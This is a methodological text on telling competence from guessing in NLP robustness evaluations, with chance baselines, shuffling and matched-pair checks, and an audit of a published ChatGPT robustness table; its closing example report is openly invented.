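Their way of measuring chance is easy to apply to entailment tests. The evaluator pairs a model's answer to each original item with its answer to the altered version of a different item, and counts how often the two match. If the model answers "entailment" at a rate *q* on the original items and *q*′ on the altered ones, the expected match rate is *qq*′ + (1 − *q*)(1 − *q*′). This is the own-rate baseline with a second set of answers in place of the correct labels. For example, a model that answers "entailment" on 90% of both sets has a chance level of 82%. If its actual consistency is 88%, it has achieved a third of the possible improvement over chance, (88 − 82)/(100 − 82). With a fixed chance level of 50%, the figure would be 76%. A constant guesser has a measured chance level of 100%, so its perfect consistency is no better than chance.

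## Checks that tell competence from guessing

A model whose accuracy does not drop under a shift may be competent, guessing, or following a surface cue that works on both test sets. The table lists six checks in the order an evaluator would normally run them.

| Check | Competent model | Guesser | Model that follows shallow cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum clean score | Passes | Fails | Often passes |
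| Answer counts | Close to the label balance on both sets | One answer dominates, or the answers are unrelated to the labels | Normal on the clean set, often lopsided on the shifted one |
| Damaged input | Loses accuracy when the meaning is lost | Stays at the guessing level | Survives shuffled words but not random ones |
| Matched pairs | Gets most pairs right | Gets no pairs right (constant) or a quarter (coin) | Gets few right if both items contain the cue |
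| New answer order or label words | Makes the same choice | Follows the position or the label word, or chooses at random | Makes the same choice |
| More training data | Both scores rise | Neither rises | The clean score rises and the shifted one doesn't |

### Setting a minimum clean score

The earlier calculation for QNLI gave a minimum accuracy of about 66%, below which the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps can't be estimated precisely enough. That minimum allows only for sampling error. An early system that just averaged word vectors scored 72.1%, so a model could pass by comparing words. A better minimum is the higher of the score needed for precision and the best shallow baseline's score plus a margin for sampling error. On QNLI that means at least the mid-70s.

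Published minimums tend to be higher. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) runs stress tests only on models with at least 85% clean accuracy, because those are the models someone might deploy. The same accuracy minimum is stricter when there are more labels. If the labels are balanced, 85% accuracy is an above-chance share of 70% with two labels, 78% with three and 83% with ten. Stating the minimum as an above-chance share removes this dependence on the number of labels.

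A minimum score can also exclude a model worth studying. A model trained on WANLI, a higher-quality entailment dataset, scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test set. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues made an exception to their minimum for it and found that it held up on every part of HANS, unlike the models trained on older datasets. Reporting such a model separately is better than leaving it out.

Durgule (2026) points out in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* that measurements of how an adversarial attack unfolds can look smooth and stable because a weak model was already failing. Durgule therefore analysed only images that each network had classified correctly before the attack. The three networks, which sort pictures of clothing into ten classes, had accuracies between 84% and 92% on unattacked images, although Durgule did not set this range as a threshold in advance.

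Reaching a minimum accuracy makes a model's robustness result interpretable, but it isn't evidence that the model is robust. The most accurate of Durgule's networks, at 91.6%, got none of 10,000 images right under the stronger attack. The least accurate, at 84.4%, had trained on attacked images and got 68.2% right under that attack.

Keeping only the correctly answered items doesn't replace the minimum either, because a guesser gets about half the items on a balanced test right by luck.

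### Counting the answers

The number of times a model gives each answer limits its accuracy. If a share *p* of the items are entailed and the model answers "entailment" on a share *q*, at least |*p* − *q*| of its answers must be wrong, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − |*p* − *q*|

If a model has 85% accuracy on the clean set, the share of examples it labels as entailment can differ from the true share by at most 15 points. Its predicted-label counts on the shifted set are more informative.

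In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on only 16 MNLI items per label, using a prompt with a blank that the model fills with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". On HANS, the model got 98.7% of the entailed items right but only 7.4% of the non-entailed items. It must have answered "entailment" on about 96% of all items, which limits its accuracy to 54%, and it scored 53%.

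The model's 66.7% on MNLI shows that it was following a cue, like the models first tested on HANS, and not simply giving a constant answer. Evenly split answers don't rule out guessing, since flipping a coin would also produce them, so the evaluator should also check informedness.

### Shuffling the words

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested whether models trained on GLUE tasks depend on word order. They fine-tuned the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on six two-way tasks, leaving out WNLI because models barely beat guessing on it. For each model and task, they prepared the items in four steps:

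1. Keep development items in which the text to be altered is a single sentence of more than three tokens.
2. Keep only the items that the model answers correctly.
3. Remove items at random from the larger class until the two labels are balanced.
4. Shuffle the words of one sentence (the question in QNLI and the hypothesis in RTE) and leave the other text alone.

Accuracy on these items before shuffling is 100% by construction. The next table shows accuracy after shuffling, averaged over the three models and ten random shuffles. The QQP task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, and the CoLA task is to decide whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

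| Task | Single words shuffled | Groups of three words shuffled | Two nouns swapped | Sensitivity to single-word shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 89.4% | 95.3% | 94.3% | 0.21 |
| QQP | 83.2% | 89.0% | 86.9% | 0.34 |
| RTE | 75.7% | 85.2% | 85.9% | 0.49 |
| CoLA | 50.7% | 56.4% | 71.8% | 0.99 |

The last column comes from their formula for word-order sensitivity,

*s* = (100 − *a*)/(100 − *b*)

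where *a* is accuracy after shuffling and *b* is the guessing level, here 50. A model that ignores word order scores 0, and one that falls to the guessing level scores 1. For QNLI, the calculation is (100 − 89.4)/50 = 0.21. Because these items start at 100%, *s* is simply 1 minus the above-chance share kept.

Guessing can't explain the QNLI result. A model that guessed at random, anew for each text, would fall to 50%, and one that always gave the same label would have no items left after balancing, because it would never get the other label right. But the result isn't evidence of understanding either, because most of the answers stayed the same without the grammar of the question. The models must have relied largely on which words the question and the sentence contain.

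In the QNLI version of RoBERTa, Pham and colleagues found 15 attention heads that link similar words in the two texts. Attention heads are components that control which words influence each other. Disabling these 15 cut accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while disabling 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%.

CoLA's 50.7% has a different explanation. Shuffling usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, so the models were mostly correct to answer "unacceptable", and they scored near 50% only because the scoring kept the original labels. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) ran a similar experiment on CoLA's unbalanced development data in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*. BERT still accepted 114 of 967 sentences with shuffled word pairs and 185 with shuffled groups of three.

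### Lucky guesses among the correct answers

RTE's higher sensitivity may partly reflect weaker models. The filter keeps lucky guesses, about half of which become wrong after any rewording, as in the earlier attack example. If all of a model's errors on a balanced test are unlucky guesses, it has about as many lucky ones. With clean accuracy *A*, its expected accuracy after a harmless change is then

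1 − (1 − *A*)/(2*A*)

RoBERTa-base had a clean accuracy of 72.2% on RTE, so the formula predicts a score of 80.7% after a change that affects only guesses. It scored 80.8% after shuffling, so its apparent sensitivity to word order could be entirely due to guessing. RoBERTa-large had a clean accuracy of 80.9%, for which the formula predicts 88.2%. It scored only 73.9% after shuffling, so it probably did use word order. These comparisons are rough because only about 140 RTE items passed the filter for RoBERTa-base.

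### What shuffling can't settle

People can often unscramble a sentence, so Pham and colleagues are too strict when they argue that a system that truly understands language should reject shuffled text or perform at chance on it. For example, a person would probably understand their shuffled question "Apollo the Phillips How missions long did manage?", which is paired with a sentence giving the dates when Phillips managed Apollo.

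Swapping two nouns is a better test because the sentence stays grammatical while its meaning usually changes. RoBERTa still answered "entailment" when a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions was changed to how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions. However, a charitable reader might assume the swapped nouns were a mistake, and many swaps don't change the correct label.

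Unscrambling is a more serious possibility with recent models. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether reasoning models can extract the answer to a competition mathematics problem from a damaged version of the reasoning. Scores ranged from 62% to 90% when the words were in random order, but fell to between 0% and 2.7% when random words replaced the originals.

An entailment evaluation should therefore include both kinds of damage. Replacing words with random ones should reduce the accuracy of both competent models and cue followers to the guessing level, and leave a guesser's accuracy unchanged. If a model still scores well above guessing, either it is getting information from the undamaged text or the damage has not worked.

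Models can also learn to detect word order without using it for the task. Al-Negheimish and colleagues added a third label, "invalid", and trained BERT to give it to shuffled text. On RTE, BERT then labelled at least 94% of the shuffled items invalid, but only 0.4% of the normal ones. Ordinary training on RTE evidently does little to teach a model to check word order.

Shuffling the words in both texts of HANS items shows why the labels need separate scores. Kavumba and colleagues' MNLI-trained model got 99.0% of entailed lexical-overlap items right in normal order and 92.3% after shuffling. For non-entailed ones, it got 9.3% right in normal order and 6.8% after shuffling. They conclude that the model hardly relies on meaning, which fits these figures.

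On the same part of HANS, by contrast, their SNLI-trained model's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 16.7% on non-entailed items, but only from 87.8% to 80.7% on entailed items. Its informedness dropped from 0.45 to about zero, which accuracy on entailed items alone would not have shown. The model had therefore been using word order, though the results varied a lot between its three training runs.

Any change to a test item may change its correct label. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues used GPT-4 to check MNLI items that automated attacks had edited to make a model answer incorrectly. For three of the five attacks, about 40% of the edits had changed the correct label, although GPT-4's error rate was an estimated 10% to 20%. A competent model that changes its answer on those items is wrongly marked as incorrect.

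### Scoring matched pairs

A matched pair is two nearly identical items with different correct labels. For example, adding a starting date to the *Digimon* sentence would change that QNLI item's label from "not entailment" to "entailment". The model answers each item separately and gets credit only if both answers are right.

| Model | Items right | Pairs right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
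| Always gives the same answer | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Follows a cue that both items contain | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Solves half the pairs, gives a constant answer on the rest | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves half the pairs, tosses a coin on the rest | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |

A guesser that answers the two items in a pair independently can expect to get at most 25% of pairs right. If it answers "entailment" with probability *q*, its expected score is *q*(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 0.5. At that rate, its score on 100 pairs has a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points.

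Kavumba and colleagues give an example that pairs the hypothesis "The doctor advised the president" with two premises. One premise is the passive version of the hypothesis, and the other is "The president advised the doctor". Their model answered "entailment" both times, so it got one item right but not the pair. The model could have relied on word overlap or always answered "entailment", and this pair can't distinguish the two, so the counts on other data matter.

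A pair exposes guessing only when the guess relies on cues that both items share. If the writer always creates the non-entailed version by adding "not", a model can get every pair right by looking for that word. Writers should therefore vary their edits, and the evaluator should run a bigram baseline on the finished pairs.

Pair scores are lower than item scores even for good models. If a model gets a share *a* of the items right, the share of pairs with both items right must lie between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. Larger sets lower the score further. A model with a 90% chance of getting each item right, independently of the others, would get every item right in only 66% of sets of four.

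This affects how to interpret the contrast sets in *Whispers of Doubt*, which are groups of similar items that usually have different answers. Flan-T5-11B scored much higher on the original items than on whole sets, and Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues take this as a sign of weakness. But some of the gap is expected, because a model must answer every item in a set correctly to get the set right. It would be fairer to compare the model's set score with the score expected from a model that has the same item accuracy but makes independent errors. The sets are still worth making, and an expert can write about 1,000 items in a week.

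### Changing the order and names of the answers

When a prompt offers two options, a model may always pick the first one. Such a model is never right on the same item in both orders, while a model that guesses at random is right in both on about 25% of items. A competent model should choose the same answer in either order.

Swapping the order of the answer options doesn't catch a model that always picks the word "entailment". To catch that, the evaluator can use arbitrary labels, such as A for "entailment" and B for "not entailment", and reverse their meanings in a second run. Similarly, asking the opposite question, such as whether the sentence lacks the answer, can catch a model that always says "yes". But a model that fails the opposite question may only be bad at handling negation.

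In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) shuffled the answers in MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge and problem solving. They tested ten models, all now old, on the original and two shuffled versions. They measured the share of questions each model got right in both the original and a shuffled version, averaged over the two shuffles. This share can't exceed the model's original score, so their finding that every model did worse was almost guaranteed.

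Guessing explains most of the loss. If a model with accuracy *a* solves some questions and guesses among *n* options on the rest, guessing again for each new order, it should be right both times on

*a* − (1 − *a*)/*n*

| Model | Original score | Right both times | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B Instruct | 80.3% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 66.4% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
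| Mistral-7B Instruct | 59.3% | 46.5% | 49.1% |
| Falcon-40B Instruct | 54.7% | 39.8% | 43.4% |
| Gemma-7B Instruct | 51.7% | 38.0% | 39.6% |

All ten models are within four points of the prediction. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues describe the drops as a serious lack of robustness, especially on problem-solving questions. Gemma lost 43% of its score on those questions, but the formula predicts a 39% loss from guessing alone. Their metric works better as a score that filters out lucky answers, which was also one of their aims. Only the part of the drop beyond the prediction suggests that order affects questions a model can otherwise solve.

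Order can affect scores on two-way tests too. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that GPT-4o's and GPT-4o mini's scores on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, changed with the order of the input. Swapping the sentences can change the correct answer on an entailment test, though not on MRPC, so an evaluator testing entailment should reorder only the answer options.

Testing one alternative version of a question is rarely enough. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, differed by one point in performance. But the larger model gave the same answer to all 24 versions of 78% of the questions, compared with 56% for the smaller one. No type of change stood out as especially disruptive, so a random mix of versions is a reasonable choice.

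### Adding training data

More training examples should raise both clean and shifted accuracy if a model is learning the task, but only clean accuracy if it is learning a cue that fails on the shifted set. If a model is guessing, its scores don't change, as BERT's didn't on WNLI.

Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on 8 to 100 examples from COPA, a test in which the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects of an event. They divided the test items by whether most of their models still chose correctly when the words in both answers were shuffled. They treated success on a shuffled item as a sign that the item contains a cue.

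| Training examples | Items with cues | Items without cues | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83.0% | 55.7% | 78.1% |
| 32 | 82.4% | 53.5% | 77.1% |
| 100 | 87.9% | 54.2% | 81.7% |

The overall gain of 3.6 points came entirely from the items with cues. On the items without cues, the model stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. But these make up only about a fifth of COPA's 500 test items, so the standard error is about 5 points and a small gain could have gone unnoticed. They also probably include the hardest items, since the split counted every item that the models failed as having no cues.

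Kavumba and colleagues also split the same test by whether the answers alone give away the correct choice. The added examples raised accuracy in both groups, from 79.1% to 84.6% with such cues and from 77.4% to 80.0% without them. An evaluator who reports this check should name the cue used to split the test, because one split can suggest real learning while another suggests a shortcut.

### When a chance score hides ability

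A model that can do the task may still fail these checks because of the reply format, the prompt, the label words or the decision threshold. The evaluator should first count the replies that the scoring script can't parse and calculate accuracy on the rest. If that accuracy is high, the problem is mostly the format, although the model may have given parseable replies only on the easier items.

The next step is to see whether the model ranks the items correctly. If it provides probabilities, the evaluator can compare those of the two label words and calculate the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. If it doesn't, a requested rating from 0 to 100 can serve instead. For a guesser, 95% of AUC values fall within 0.07 of 0.5 on RTE's development set and within 0.015 on QNLI's. The standard error is

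√((*n*₁ + *n*₀ + 1)/(12*n*₁*n*₀))

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of entailed and non-entailed items.

If a model's AUC is well above 0.5 but its accuracy is at chance, this suggests a poorly placed threshold or a preference for one label word. How much accuracy a better threshold could recover depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores for each label are normally distributed with equal spread and the labels are balanced, the best threshold gives about 57% accuracy at an AUC of 0.6, 72% at 0.8 and 82% at 0.9. The threshold needs to be chosen on separate labelled items, because choosing it on the test set would raise even a guesser's score.

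An AUC near 0.5 is harder to interpret because the prompt may not have made the task clear. Trying other wordings and label words helps, provided the result includes the correction for choosing the best of many prompts. An AUC well below 0.5 suggests reversed labels or a misleading cue.

The remaining option is to fine-tune the model on a few dozen or a few hundred items and test it on both sets. Even a few dozen can be enough. Kavumba and colleagues' RoBERTa-large reached 78.0% on SNLI with 16 examples per label (48 in total), where guessing would score about 33%. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model that much about language, so it probably had most of what it needed before fine-tuning.

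Fine-tuning can also teach a model surface cues, so the evaluator should train a bigram baseline on the same examples. If both improve by the same amount, the model may have learned only what the baseline did. Success on the clean set also may not carry over to other test sets, since RoBERTa-large scored 53% on HANS after similar training on MNLI.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Many unreadable replies, good accuracy on the rest | Reply format |
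| Chance accuracy, AUC well above 0.5 | Threshold or label word |
| AUC near 0.5 with some prompts and high with others | Prompt |
| AUC near 0.5 with every prompt, but a small fine-tune beats the bigram baseline | Ability that the prompts didn't bring out |
| Chance results throughout | No sign of ability, though a different method might still find some |

The fine-tuned model is a new model, so its robustness should not be reported as the original's. Anyone who uses the original with the failed prompt will get chance accuracy, however well the model could do after fine-tuning.

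### Shifts that strong models survive

A capable model does sometimes show only a small drop. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues collected combinations of training and test data from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022. In 62 of these, the test data came from a different source. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and examined the five with the best clean scores in each case. In 15 of the 62 combinations (24%), at least one of the five lost no more than 3 points.

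They advise against using those combinations to study robustness, since good models no longer have trouble with them. This is sensible, but a small drop can also mean that the new set is easier. Calderon and colleagues found that, conversely, a large drop often reflects a harder set. Label balance matters too. For one shifted version of QNLI, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues paired questions with misleading sentences and labelled those pairs "not entailment". If the set contains only such pairs, a model that always gives that answer would score 100%.

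Models with at least 85% clean accuracy still had trouble with harder tests. The best scores on HANS were 98.9% for the lexical overlap part, but only 71.2% for constituent and 70.3% for subsequence. The same table gives 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which must be a mistake, because the three parts are equal in size and a model with the best score on each would average only about 80%.

The review also tested Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, by prompting it with a few examples rather than fine-tuning it. By the same 3-point rule, it passed on 40% of 52 combinations, so it seemed more robust than the fine-tuned models. But that count required no minimum clean accuracy, and Mistral-7B's clean and shifted scores were often both low. On entailment, its clean accuracy was below 70%. The April 2024 revision requires more than 90% clean accuracy, lists 14 combinations that fine-tuned models handle well, and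 no longer gives a percentage for Mistral-7B.

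## Auditing a published robustness table and reporting a new one

Most of these checks need the model's individual answers. A published table usually gives only scores, but a reader who also knows the test sets' label counts can learn a lot from them. One such table appears in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023). The February 2023 paper compared ChatGPT with nine other language models, all ten now old, on adversarial and unfamiliar text. Most of the models received an instruction and a test item, with no worked examples. On the entailment tests, the study instead used versions of DeBERTa and BART that were already fine-tuned for entailment.

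### How AdvGLUE selects its items

Five of the study's tests come from AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of GLUE that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Adversarial GLUE*. They built most of it in four steps:

1. Take items from GLUE's development sets, including 1,000 from QNLI and all 277 from RTE.
2. Alter the text with automatic attacks on three models (BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models). Some attacks add typos or swap in synonyms, while others rephrase a whole sentence.
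3. Keep an altered item only if it fools all three models and stays close to the original. For attacks on single words, this means changing at most 15% of the words.
4. Show the item to five people, and keep it only if at least four agree on a label and that label matches the original one.

About 95% of the altered QNLI items failed step 3 or 4. Wang, Xu and colleagues then added human-written items and items with irrelevant text, which skipped the human check. In one QNLI example, the question is about the population of the Dutch Republic, and the sentence breaks off just before the number. Adding a random web address to the question changed all three models' answers from "not entailment" to "entailment".

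This selection works against models similar to the three that the attacks targeted. A newly trained BERT-large scored 91.9% on ordinary QNLI but only 39.8% on AdvGLUE's 968 QNLI test items, well below chance. The test set is not balanced, so always answering "not entailment" would score 59.3%. Only two of the ten models that Wang, Xu and colleagues tested beat that score, although all ten scored above 91% on ordinary QNLI.

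The test labels are hidden, so the ChatGPT study used the much smaller development sets, with 148 items for QNLI and 81 for RTE. The QNLI items are split evenly between the two labels, while 35 of the RTE items are entailed and 46 are not.

### Turning error rates into counts

The study reports an "attack success rate" for each model, where lower is better, and for random guessing, which has a rate of 50.0% on each two-way test and 66.7% on each three-way test. On QNLI, the rates correspond to whole numbers of errors out of 148. The p-values come from the exact binomial test against a fair coin.

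| Model | Reported rate | Errors | Correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 34.5% | 51 | 97 | 0.0002 |
| text-davinci-003 | 38.5% | 57 | 91 | 0.0065 |
| text-davinci-002 | 45.3% | 67 | 81 | 0.29 |
| DeBERTa-L | 46.6% | 69 | 79 | 0.46 |
| GPT-J-6B | 50.0% | 74 | 74 | 1 |
| Flan-T5-L | 50.0% | 74 | 74 | 1 |
| BLOOM | 50.0% | 74 | 74 | 1 |
| BART-L | 52.0% | 77 | 71 | 0.68 |
| OPT-66B | 52.7% | 78 | 70 | 0.57 |
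| GPT-NeoX-20B | 54.0% | 80 | 68 | 0.37 |

Only ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, a slightly earlier OpenAI model, reach the 87 correct answers that a single model needs for a significant result. The other eight results are compatible with guessing, but with so few items they are also compatible with modest ability.

If all ten models were guessing at random, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one would differ significantly from 50%. The simplest correction for testing ten models divides the 5% significance threshold by ten, which raises the number of correct answers needed to 92. ChatGPT still passes easily, but text-davinci-003 falls one answer short.

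That doesn't mean text-davinci-003 was guessing. It also got 53 of the 81 RTE items right, which brings its total across the two entailment tests to 144 out of 229, with a p-value of about 0.0001. This result would remain significant after correction for ten models. A claim about one model chosen in advance, as ChatGPT was here, doesn't need that correction.

Error counts also help in judging one model's lead over another. Wang, Hu and colleagues write that ChatGPT outperforms all the others on every adversarial classification test. On sentiment classification (SST-2), it made 59 errors and Flan-T5 made 60. The results page Microsoft published with the study's code also includes T0, which is missing from the paper's table. T0's rate of 36.5% on SST-2 corresponds to 54 errors, fewer than either. ChatGPT's leads on most of the other tests are larger, so its overall advantage is more convincing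 than its lead on SST-2.

### Two models with almost the same results

GPT-J-6B has 6 billion parameters and BLOOM has 176 billion, yet their results are identical in seven of the table's eight columns and differ only on a medical diagnosis test. Five of the seven matching results come from tests with known label counts, so readers can check whether giving the same answer every time would produce those five results.

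In the next table, the constant answer is always the first option listed in the study's prompt. QQP asks whether two questions are equivalent, and the ANLI items come from the third round of Adversarial NLI.

| Test | Label counts | Constant answer | Its error rate | GPT-J and BLOOM | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 76 positive, 72 negative | "positive" | 48.6% | 48.7% | 40.5% |
| QQP | 32 equivalent, 46 not | "equivalent" | 59.0% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
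| QNLI | 74 entailed, 74 not | "entailment" | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| RTE | 35 entailed, 46 not | "entailment" | 56.8% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| ANLI | 402 entailed, 402 neutral, 396 contradictory | "entailment" | 66.5% | 66.5% | 68.6% |

The small mismatch on SST-2 probably comes from rounding twice. The exact rate, 72 out of 148, is 48.649%, which rounds to 48.65% and then to 48.7%. ChatGPT's 18.0% on QQP has the same explanation, since 14 errors out of 78 is 17.949%.

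A model that guessed at random would match all five constant-answer counts only about once in ten million attempts. So the figures for GPT-J and BLOOM almost certainly come from constant answers, although this is an inference from the table and the study doesn't report it. The sixth adversarial test, MNLI, can't be checked this way because the study used 121 items from one of two MNLI sets, and the published label counts combine both sets. Hugging Face lists only their sizes separately.

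The constant answers may have come from the script that extracted the labels rather than from the models. GPT-J and BLOOM continue the text they receive, and software often returns the prompt together with the continuation. A script that searched this combined text for a label would always find the first option in the prompt, whatever the model wrote.

Flan-T5 scores the same as the constant answer on QQP, QNLI and RTE but not on SST-2 or ANLI. On those first three tests, the second label contains the first, as "not_entailment" contains "entailment". A script that looked for "entailment" anywhere in a reply would count both answers as "entailment". Flan-T5 could also have given the same answer every time on these tests, and the saved replies would show which happened. QCRI's *QNLI* describes another adversarial test where this mistake is possible, with the labels "Containment" and "No Containment".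 A scoring script should compare the whole reply with each label, or look for the longer label first.

Copying errors are another possibility. The paper's Flan-T5 row has the same results on two tests of unfamiliar data as T0 has on Microsoft's page, while its adversarial results match the page's T5 row almost exactly. Someone may have combined the two models' results by mistake. Copying could also explain why GPT-J and BLOOM share so many figures, but at least one of those rows would still need another explanation, because the shared figures match the scores from always giving the same answer.

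BLOOM's QNLI rate is 49.7% on Microsoft's page, compared with 50.0% in the paper. No number of errors out of 148 gives 49.7%, but 73 out of 147 does, so the page's figure may leave out one item. Giving the same answer every time would still fit this rate, because removing one item from a balanced set leaves 73 of one label and 74 of the other. According to the page, the models' output needs some manual processing, which could account for the missing item.

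One matching figure would be much weaker evidence. BART also has an error rate of 56.8% on RTE, but on QNLI its error rate of 52.0% rules out a constant answer.

### What the attack success rate measures

Wang, Hu and colleagues take their definition of attack success from *Adversarial GLUE*, where it measures how well an attack works. The printed formula divides by zero whenever a model gets the original item wrong. The intended measure is presumably the usual one, the share of correctly answered original items that the model gets wrong after the attack.

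A coin guesser is expected to score 50% on both attack success rate and plain error rate, so the random row doesn't show which one the study used. But a constant guesser's attack success rate is 0%, as explained earlier, while its plain error rate on a balanced test is 50%, the same figure the study reports for GPT-J and BLOOM on QNLI.

The denominators provide more general evidence. All ten RTE rates correspond to whole numbers of errors out of 81, which is true of only about 8% of percentages with one decimal place. If each rate covered only items whose originals the model got right, the denominator would vary from model to model. The table therefore almost certainly reports plain error rates on the altered items. The usual definition also could not apply to some AdvGLUE items, because people wrote them from scratch and they have no original.

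Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that some papers count an attack as successful only if the model got the original input right, while others don't require this. A paper that counts all errors should call them errors, since "attack success" suggests that the attack caused them.

### What the missing clean scores leave open

The study gives no accuracies on the original GLUE items, so its table can't show how much accuracy any model lost. ChatGPT scored 65.5% on the adversarial QNLI items. It would have kept 78% of its above-chance accuracy if it had scored 70% on comparable clean items, but only 39% if it had scored 90%.

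The gap matters even more for models near 50%. A model could score 50% because an attack destroyed its ability to do the task, or because it could never do the task with that prompt. The study's QNLI prompt asks whether the question and sentence are "entailment or not_entailment". It doesn't explain that "entailment" means the sentence contains the answer, so a model could fail without any attack.

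Wang, Hu and colleagues deserve credit for including a random row and drawing attention to it. They write that most of the models are only slightly better than random guessing and that some don't beat it, which the counts confirm. But they also describe these results as adversarial vulnerability and a major threat to applications. That conclusion needs evidence that the models did better before the attacks, since the attacks had no effect on GPT-J if it always answered "entailment".

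They also describe DeBERTa's results on QQP and QNLI as great performance for a small model. On QQP, DeBERTa got 47 of 78 items right, one more than it would have by always answering "not equivalent". On QNLI, it got 79 of 148 right, which random guessing could easily match. A majority-class row would have made the QQP result easier to judge.

The study acknowledges limits including its small test sets and single prompts. ChatGPT had no programming interface at the time, which made larger tests difficult. ChatGPT might also have seen ordinary GLUE items in training, and memorised answers would raise its clean score and exaggerate its loss. Even so, reporting a clean score with a warning about memorisation would have been more useful than reporting none.

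*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a later study, shows how much clean scores add. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE's larger test set and on corresponding clean GLUE items. It used three prompts, and the table shows results for two of them. The last column assumes a guessing level of 50%.

| Model and prompt | Clean QNLI | Adversarial QNLI | Drop | Above-chance share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
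| GPT-4, basic prompt | 87.8% | 80.2% | 7.7 points | 80% |
| GPT-3.5, basic prompt | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points | 60% |
| GPT-4, fuller task description | 81.6% | 71.3% | 10.3 points | 67% |
| GPT-3.5, fuller task description | 73.4% | 65.0% | 8.4 points | 64% |

GPT-3.5's 67.0% is close to the 65.5% in the earlier study, but the clean score shows that the model could do the task and lost about 11 points. With the fuller task description, GPT-3.5's accuracy drops less than GPT-4's, but GPT-4 keeps a slightly larger share of its above-chance accuracy. The two shares are too close to rank the models, and they are approximate because 59% of the adversarial items are not entailed and the study doesn't report how often each model gave each answer.

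Wang, Chen and colleagues report how often a model gave an answer outside the allowed options. For GPT-3.5 with the third prompt, this rate rose from 2.6% on clean items to 9.8% on adversarial ones, averaged over all the tasks. Some of the model's lost accuracy with that prompt therefore comes from unusable replies, which accuracy figures alone would not show.

Four years before the ChatGPT study appeared, Carlini and colleagues advised evaluators to "Report clean model accuracy when not under attack". They list this among the points that can invalidate a robustness claim if an evaluation gets them wrong. They were writing mainly about defences against attacks, and argued that a defence may not be worth having if it makes the model worse on ordinary inputs. On a two-way test, evaluators also need the clean score to tell whether a model lost its ability or never had any.

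The best clean items for calculating a drop in score are the originals of the adversarial items. A whole development set may be harder or easier than the items that survived selection, and that difference would look like an effect of the attack. For human-written items without originals, the evaluator should report the score separately and not calculate a drop.

### An example report

This report describes an invented experiment. A language model answered QNLI's development items and 2,000 new question-sentence pairs from news articles. The evaluator tried five prompts on 500 separate training items, chose the best one and used it for both test sets. Before seeing any news scores, the evaluator decided to call the model robust only if it kept at least 80% of its above-chance accuracy.

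| | Clean (QNLI) | Shifted (news) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 5,463 | 2,000 |
| Correct labels: entailment / not entailment | 2,702 / 2,761 | 800 / 1,200 |
| Model's answers: entailment / not entailment / unreadable | 2,791 / 2,672 / 0 | 940 / 1,060 / 0 |
| **Accuracy (95% interval)** | **88.5% (87.5% to 89.5%)** | **77.0% (74.6% to 79.4%)** |
| Always "entailment" | 49.5% | 40.0% |
| Always "not entailment" | 50.5% | 60.0% |
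| Own-rate baseline | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| Bigram baseline, with cross-text pairs | 66.0% | 56.5% |
| Model's accuracy where the bigram baseline is wrong | 84.0% | 71.3% |
| Entailed items right / other items right | 90.0% / 87.0% | 80.0% / 75.0% |
| Informedness (95% interval) | 0.77 (0.75 to 0.79) | 0.55 (0.50 to 0.60) |
| Above-chance share | 77% | 53% |
| Above-chance share kept (95% interval) | – | 69% (63% to 76%) |
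| Prompts tried | 5, on separate items | None; same prompt |

The model can do the task on both sets, but it is not robust to this shift, because it kept only 69% of its above-chance accuracy.

The report includes both constant answers because QNLI's training labels are evenly split. The above-chance shares use the own-rate baselines as their guessing levels. The intervals account for items that share a passage, so they are somewhat wider than those from the usual formula.

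The bigram baseline was trained on QNLI and scores lower on the news items than always answering "not entailment", so the word clues it learned are of little use there. The model correctly answers 71.3% of the items that this baseline gets wrong, which those clues can't explain.

The change in label balance explains little of the 11.5-point drop. If the model had kept its clean accuracy on each label, it would have scored 88.2% on the news items, 0.3 points below its clean score. The other 11.2 points come from lower accuracy on both labels. This decline could reflect harder or mislabelled news items as well as a weakness in the model, so a full report would also give human accuracy on a sample of each set.

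The interval for the share kept lies entirely below 80%, so the verdict can be firm. If it had run from 70% to 84%, the test would have been too small to decide.

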